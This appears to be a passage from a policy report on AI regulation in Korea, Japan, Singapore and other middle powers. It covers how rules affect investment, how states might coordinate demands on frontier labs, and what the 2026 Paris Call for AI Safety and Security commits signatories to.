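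The number of regional headquarters is the best evidence on the other side. The American Chamber of Commerce in Korea has complained for years that Korea has fewer than 100 while Singapore has about 5,000. It blames rigid labour law and the criminal liability of chief executives, among other things. The chamber is a lobby, but the gap is too large to dismiss. However, the gap existed long before Korea had an AI law, so it is evidence about the general business climate, not about AI rules.

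Data centres have moved in response to rules, though not AI rules. Singapore stopped approving most new ones between 2019 and early 2022 because they used too much land and electricity. Developers went across the strait to Johor in Malaysia, where capacity, including planned sites, grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than a gigawatt by 2024. Neither country had a binding AI law at the time. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) reports that Korea's charges for carrying internet traffic led global companies such as Meta to move many servers to neighbouring economies without such charges. In both cases, companies could avoid the rule by moving because it applied to the building or the traffic.

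A rough calculation shows why AI rules matter less to a data centre. A 100-megawatt site running all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs

*876 million × $0.01 = $8.76 million a year.*

The local representative and incident desk assumed earlier would cost $2 million a year. A difference in electricity prices of a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour would affect costs more than that, and industrial prices in the region differ by several cents.

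Tax rates and access to chips can matter as much as electricity supply. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let Japan and South Korea buy American AI chips without a cap but limited sales to Singapore and Malaysia. The Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. Malaysia offers a 5% corporate tax rate for up to 15 years to some businesses in the Johor-Singapore economic zone, including parts of the AI supply chain. De Mooij and Ederveen's *Taxation and Foreign Direct Investment* (2003) pooled 25 studies and found that foreign investment is typically 3.3% lower where the tax rate is one percentage point higher.

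No good study yet measures how AI laws affect investment, but two older literatures help. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares venture capital deals in Europe and the United States before and after the EU's data protection law took effect. The number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. These large effects cover only the first months under the law and concern young companies, which have less money for legal work than AI developers such as OpenAI.

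Environmental rules raise costs at a particular factory, so they should be more likely than AI rules to drive investment abroad. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, reviewed the evidence and found some adverse effects on trade and plant location, mostly in polluting industries. These effects were small compared with those of transport costs, nearby customers and skilled workers.

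For a duty to report incidents or appoint a representative, *m* is probably well below the break-even point. It could be higher for a rule on training itself, since a company can train a model anywhere with enough chips and power. To compete for developers, Japan has let them copy copyrighted works for training since 2019, and Singapore has since 2021, but neither has drawn the leading labs' main training runs away from the United States. Australia will be a better test, because Anthropic has an office in Sydney and the government plans binding safety duties with real penalties. If labs cut back there in 2027 while expanding in Tokyo, officials elsewhere should raise their estimates of *m*.

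### Investment-friendly policy in Japan, Korea and Singapore

All three governments nevertheless seem to write policy with investors in mind. Japan is the most open about it. The governing Liberal Democratic Party's 2024 white paper on AI proposed to make Japan the world's most AI-friendly country, and the cabinet adopted much the same aim in its AI basic plan of December 2025. Japan's AI law, which imposes no fines, fits that aim.

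The Korean science ministry describes its own, stricter law as "minimum regulation". *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a Stimson Center paper (Lee, 2026), reports that lawmakers say 80 to 90% of the Act promotes industry. The ministry has also put the fines on hold. Investors continue to press for lighter rules. On 25 November AMCHAM met Ha Jung-woo, vice chair of the presidential AI council, who described three national "megaprojects" in chips, data centres and AI for machines. AMCHAM's chairman, James Kim, promised to keep working for a "predictable, business-friendly policy environment", according to *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation* (Lee, 2026).

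Singapore has published voluntary frameworks for AI in general (2019), generative AI (2024) and AI agents (2026), and it uses the goodwill they earn to ask for cooperation. According to Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt*, Anthropic opened its Singapore office in October and signed a memorandum with the digital ministry that covers technical exchanges on testing standards and incident response. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, notes that the company gave no investment figure or headcount. Singapore has a channel to Anthropic's safety staff that Anthropic can close at any time.

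It is hard to say how much of this lightness comes from competition. Japan had long preferred guidance to penalties, and Korean opinion turned against strict rules partly for domestic reasons. The clearest sign of competition comes from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Reuters reported in 2023 that ASEAN had drafted a voluntary, business-friendly AI guide and sent it to Meta, IBM and Google for comment while the EU was urging Asian governments to copy its stricter approach.

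#### Rules that weigh more on small local firms

Korean start-ups complain that the AI Basic Act burdens them more than it burdens large foreign companies. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, an industry group, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply. The group's co-head, Lim Jung-wook, asked why Korea had to be first. Mok adds that nearly half of those surveyed were unfamiliar with the details, and that a company may wait 30 days, or 60 with an extension, for the ministry to decide whether its system is high-impact.

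An industry group ran the survey before the Act took effect, and its finding that companies were unprepared doesn't show that the Act harmed them. The complaint is still plausible. The Act's duties on labels and high-impact uses apply to Korean companies of any size, and the same compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $50,000 a year, a start-up with revenue of $1 million spends 5% of it, while OpenAI spends less than 0.001%. The findings on European venture capital also support the complaint.

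A Korean rule has helped a foreign rival before. From 2009, Korea required large websites to verify the real names of people who posted. Google turned off uploads and comments for YouTube's Korean setting, so users chose another country. By one widely quoted count, YouTube's share of Korean online video rose from 2% in 2008 to 74% in 2013. Better technology surely explains part of that rise, but Korean video sites also had to obey a rule that YouTube's users avoided. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, after hackers had stolen many of the names.

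A government can answer this complaint without dropping its demands on labs. It can exempt small companies from paperwork, give them templates and decide high-impact cases faster. Looser rules for the largest models would not help a start-up with 20 employees.

Clear rules may attract business. A hospital buys AI more readily if it knows who is liable when something goes wrong, and a lab can estimate the cost of complying with a duty it understands. The evidence for this is mostly what companies tell governments, and they tend to ask for predictable rules and lighter ones together. But Korea's unsettled definition of high-impact AI burdens investors without protecting anyone, so clarifying it should help with both investment and protection.

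### Four ways to act together

States don't need an agreement with each other to copy a demand that labs already meet. If Korea and Japan both ask for the incident reports that California requires, a lab gains nothing by favouring whichever drops the request. In the example, *m* is close to zero.

States can also recognise one another's tests. If nine governments each required their own $2 million test of every new model, a lab would pay $18 million and might launch late in all nine countries. If they all accepted one good test, the lab would pay $2 million plus a little for translation and local questions. Governments already do this for simpler products. Singapore has agreements with Finland, Germany and South Korea on mutual recognition of security labels for internet-connected devices. This is harder for frontier models because a lab may change them every few weeks, and a state that relies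 on British testers also depends on the access that labs choose to give Britain.

Making the same demand together helps more with some demands than others. Take four states in which a lab's stake is $30 million a year each, as in the earlier example. Retraining its model would cost $100 million whichever state asked, so no state could win that change alone. Together they put at risk

*4 × $30 million = $120 million,*

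and the lab should agree. If the demand instead cost $40 million separately in each country, the four would threaten $120 million to win something that cost $160 million, and would be no better off than one state alone. Joint demands are therefore most useful for changes to the model or its training.

Such a coalition is fragile. If one of the four drops out, the other three can put only $90 million at risk, and the lab can refuse their demand. A fifth member would let the group withstand one defection. The Southeast Asian governments that blocked Grok within a week of each other were not bound by an agreement, and none of them has yet tried a formal joint threat against a frontier lab.

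The last method is to pool purchases. At the $300 per official assumed earlier, the civil services of Korea, Japan and Singapore would together spend about $490 million a year, just under 4% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Brookings estimates that EU public purchasing totals roughly 2 trillion euros a year. Spending a thousandth of that on frontier models would add about $2.3 billion.

To build up middle powers' own industries, Brookings proposes that governments commit a fixed share of their spending in certain categories for a fixed period, starting with fields such as telecoms, defence and robotics, and open their tenders to one another's suppliers. The same group of buyers could also require audits and incident reports from any lab that wanted their business. World trade rules on procurement limit discrimination against foreign suppliers. These rules complicate favouring middle powers' industries,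 but are much less of a problem for safety conditions, since a requirement to report incidents can apply to every bidder.

### The Paris Call and what it binds

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and leaves the text open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana.

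Sources conflict on whether Japan signed. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had not. The Dutch government is the better source, and Japan probably joined after the first list came out. Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) that Takaichi told the meeting international cooperation was essential and that Japan hoped to host an AI summit soon. Korea and Singapore appear on neither list.

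| Subject | What the text contains | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework, with non-sensitive results published in a standard format | A commitment, without a date or a body to carry it out |
| Outside testing | Developers' support for independent evaluators "where appropriate" | The developer can decide what is appropriate |
| Shutdown | Means for developers to stop models under their control, including in training and internal use | A plain commitment, without inspection |
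| Safety standards | Compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | A commitment, but empty where no standard exists |
| Incidents | Recognition that better reporting has value, and a plan to explore a mechanism | No duty to report anything |
| Whistleblowers | Confidential channels provided by governments | A commitment by governments only |

The Paris Call sets no penalties. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticizes the declaration for having no means of enforcement and no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are fair. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification" among the urgent priorities, which the Canadian version omits,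 but it doesn't specify who would verify what.

Two lines are still useful to a deployer state. The promise about shutdown covers training and internal use, which foreign governments find the hardest parts of a lab's work to reach. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up little by making it, because they had already accepted controls of this kind in the White House accord, but they have now promised other governments too. The line on standards is more practical. If the Japanese government recognises a testing standard, it can remind OpenAI that its chief executive signed a promise to comply with standards that national authorities recognise. OpenAI could still refuse, though doing so would be somewhat embarrassing.

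An earlier voluntary deal did better because it had a deadline. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Most did so by then or soon afterwards, though some frameworks lacked detail. Anyone could see which companies had published. The Paris Call would be more useful if its signatories set a date for one equally visible step, such as adopting a common form for reporting incidents.

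ASEAN's arrangements on AI are no firmer. Its AI guide, published in 2024 and extended to generative AI in 2025, is voluntary. Its members largely finished negotiating a binding digital economy agreement in October 2025, but it mostly covers data flows, payments and online trade, and provides for cooperation on AI.

Pairs of countries may make more progress than larger groups. Britain and Japan announced a Frontier Technology Partnership in June 2026. 10 Downing Street's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* (2026) describes it as building on earlier agreements on cyber security, chips and digital policy. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends that Britain and Canada combine their expertise, resources and standards, because each is too small alone. Two governments with good testers could recognise each other's results without waiting for the rest of the Paris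 signatories.

### Why joint action is difficult

If Korea, Japan and Australia persuade a lab to contain its agents better during training, Singapore benefits without joining. It also avoids any American retaliation and may gain an office that the lab decides not to open in Seoul. Each of the others can reason the same way, so the group may never form. Free riding is worst for changes to a model that apply everywhere, which are also the changes that most need several states to act together.

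In the example, when all the investment goes to the state with lighter rules, a state that breaks an agreement to stay strict gets 10 instead of 8. Both states would keep the agreement if breaking it meant losing a benefit worth more than 2. Brookings describes a similar rule, which it calls contribution for access. Members that provide money, data or procurement get rights to shared computing power and models, and keep those rights only while they continue to contribute.

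States also want different things. Korea sells memory chips to the labs' suppliers and is funding rivals to the labs, Japan's SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI, and Singapore's economy depends partly on hosting foreign companies. Bennett School (2026) argues for small coalitions built on complementary strengths, and describes Vietnam's aim to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing services from 1% to 8% in ten years. Complementary strengths make it easier for members to trade with one another, but not necessarily to threaten a lab together, because some members would suffer more than others if the lab left. Brookings says that Japan and Korea still distrust each other over technology transfer.

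Common rules don't end the competition either. EU states share one AI Act, yet Brookings describes them competing over who will host computing power, whose company will lead and who will pay. Governments that can't compete by lightening their rules can still offer subsidies, land and cheap electricity. These incentives do less damage to safety, but they cost taxpayers money.

Washington can offer individual states better terms than a coalition can. In autumn 2025 it signed separate technology agreements with Britain, Japan and Korea. Newman (2026) recalls in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that President Trump offered Britain investment deals in place of trade concessions. Three months later the United States suspended its technology agreement with Britain in a trade dispute that included Britain's digital services tax. A bilateral deal can therefore be worth less than it looks, but a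 minister who turns one down has to explain the lost investment immediately.

The US government may also object to the coalition itself. Japan, Korea and the EU belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, which had 24 signatories by September. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that said membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The letter was apparently aimed at China's new AI cooperation organisation, but Brookings notes that the wording could also cover a group of middle powers with no connection to China. It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter.

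Brookings concludes that middle powers should cooperate anyway, working inside Pax Silica where their interests match and alongside it elsewhere. It calls for a project with money, customers and someone responsible for delivery. Airbus, one European precedent, had a company, a balance sheet and binding orders, and became a world leader. Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud, had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a rival to the American providers. On those criteria, the Paris Call looks much more like Gaia-X.

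Chatham House is less committed to coalitions. Its February paper lists sharing sovereignty with other countries as one of four options, alongside specialising, hedging and aligning with a superpower. In a March report, Chatham House (2026) judged that the political economy of AI made international coordination "close to impossible", and advised governments to prepare for a crisis that might break the deadlock. Its shorter pieces are more hopeful. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on past cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger together, and *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls on Britain to help them cooperate. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees Britain's G20 presidency as an opportunity, but thinks that global safeguards against losing control of AI need the United States and China to take part.

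These positions conflict less than they seem to, because only some agreements need the two superpowers. A worldwide limit on training would be useless without them, but five deployer states could require the same incident report, on the same form and within the same 72 hours, without anyone else's permission. Australia is drafting its law now and Korea is revising its own, so their officials could agree on the form before either parliament votes.
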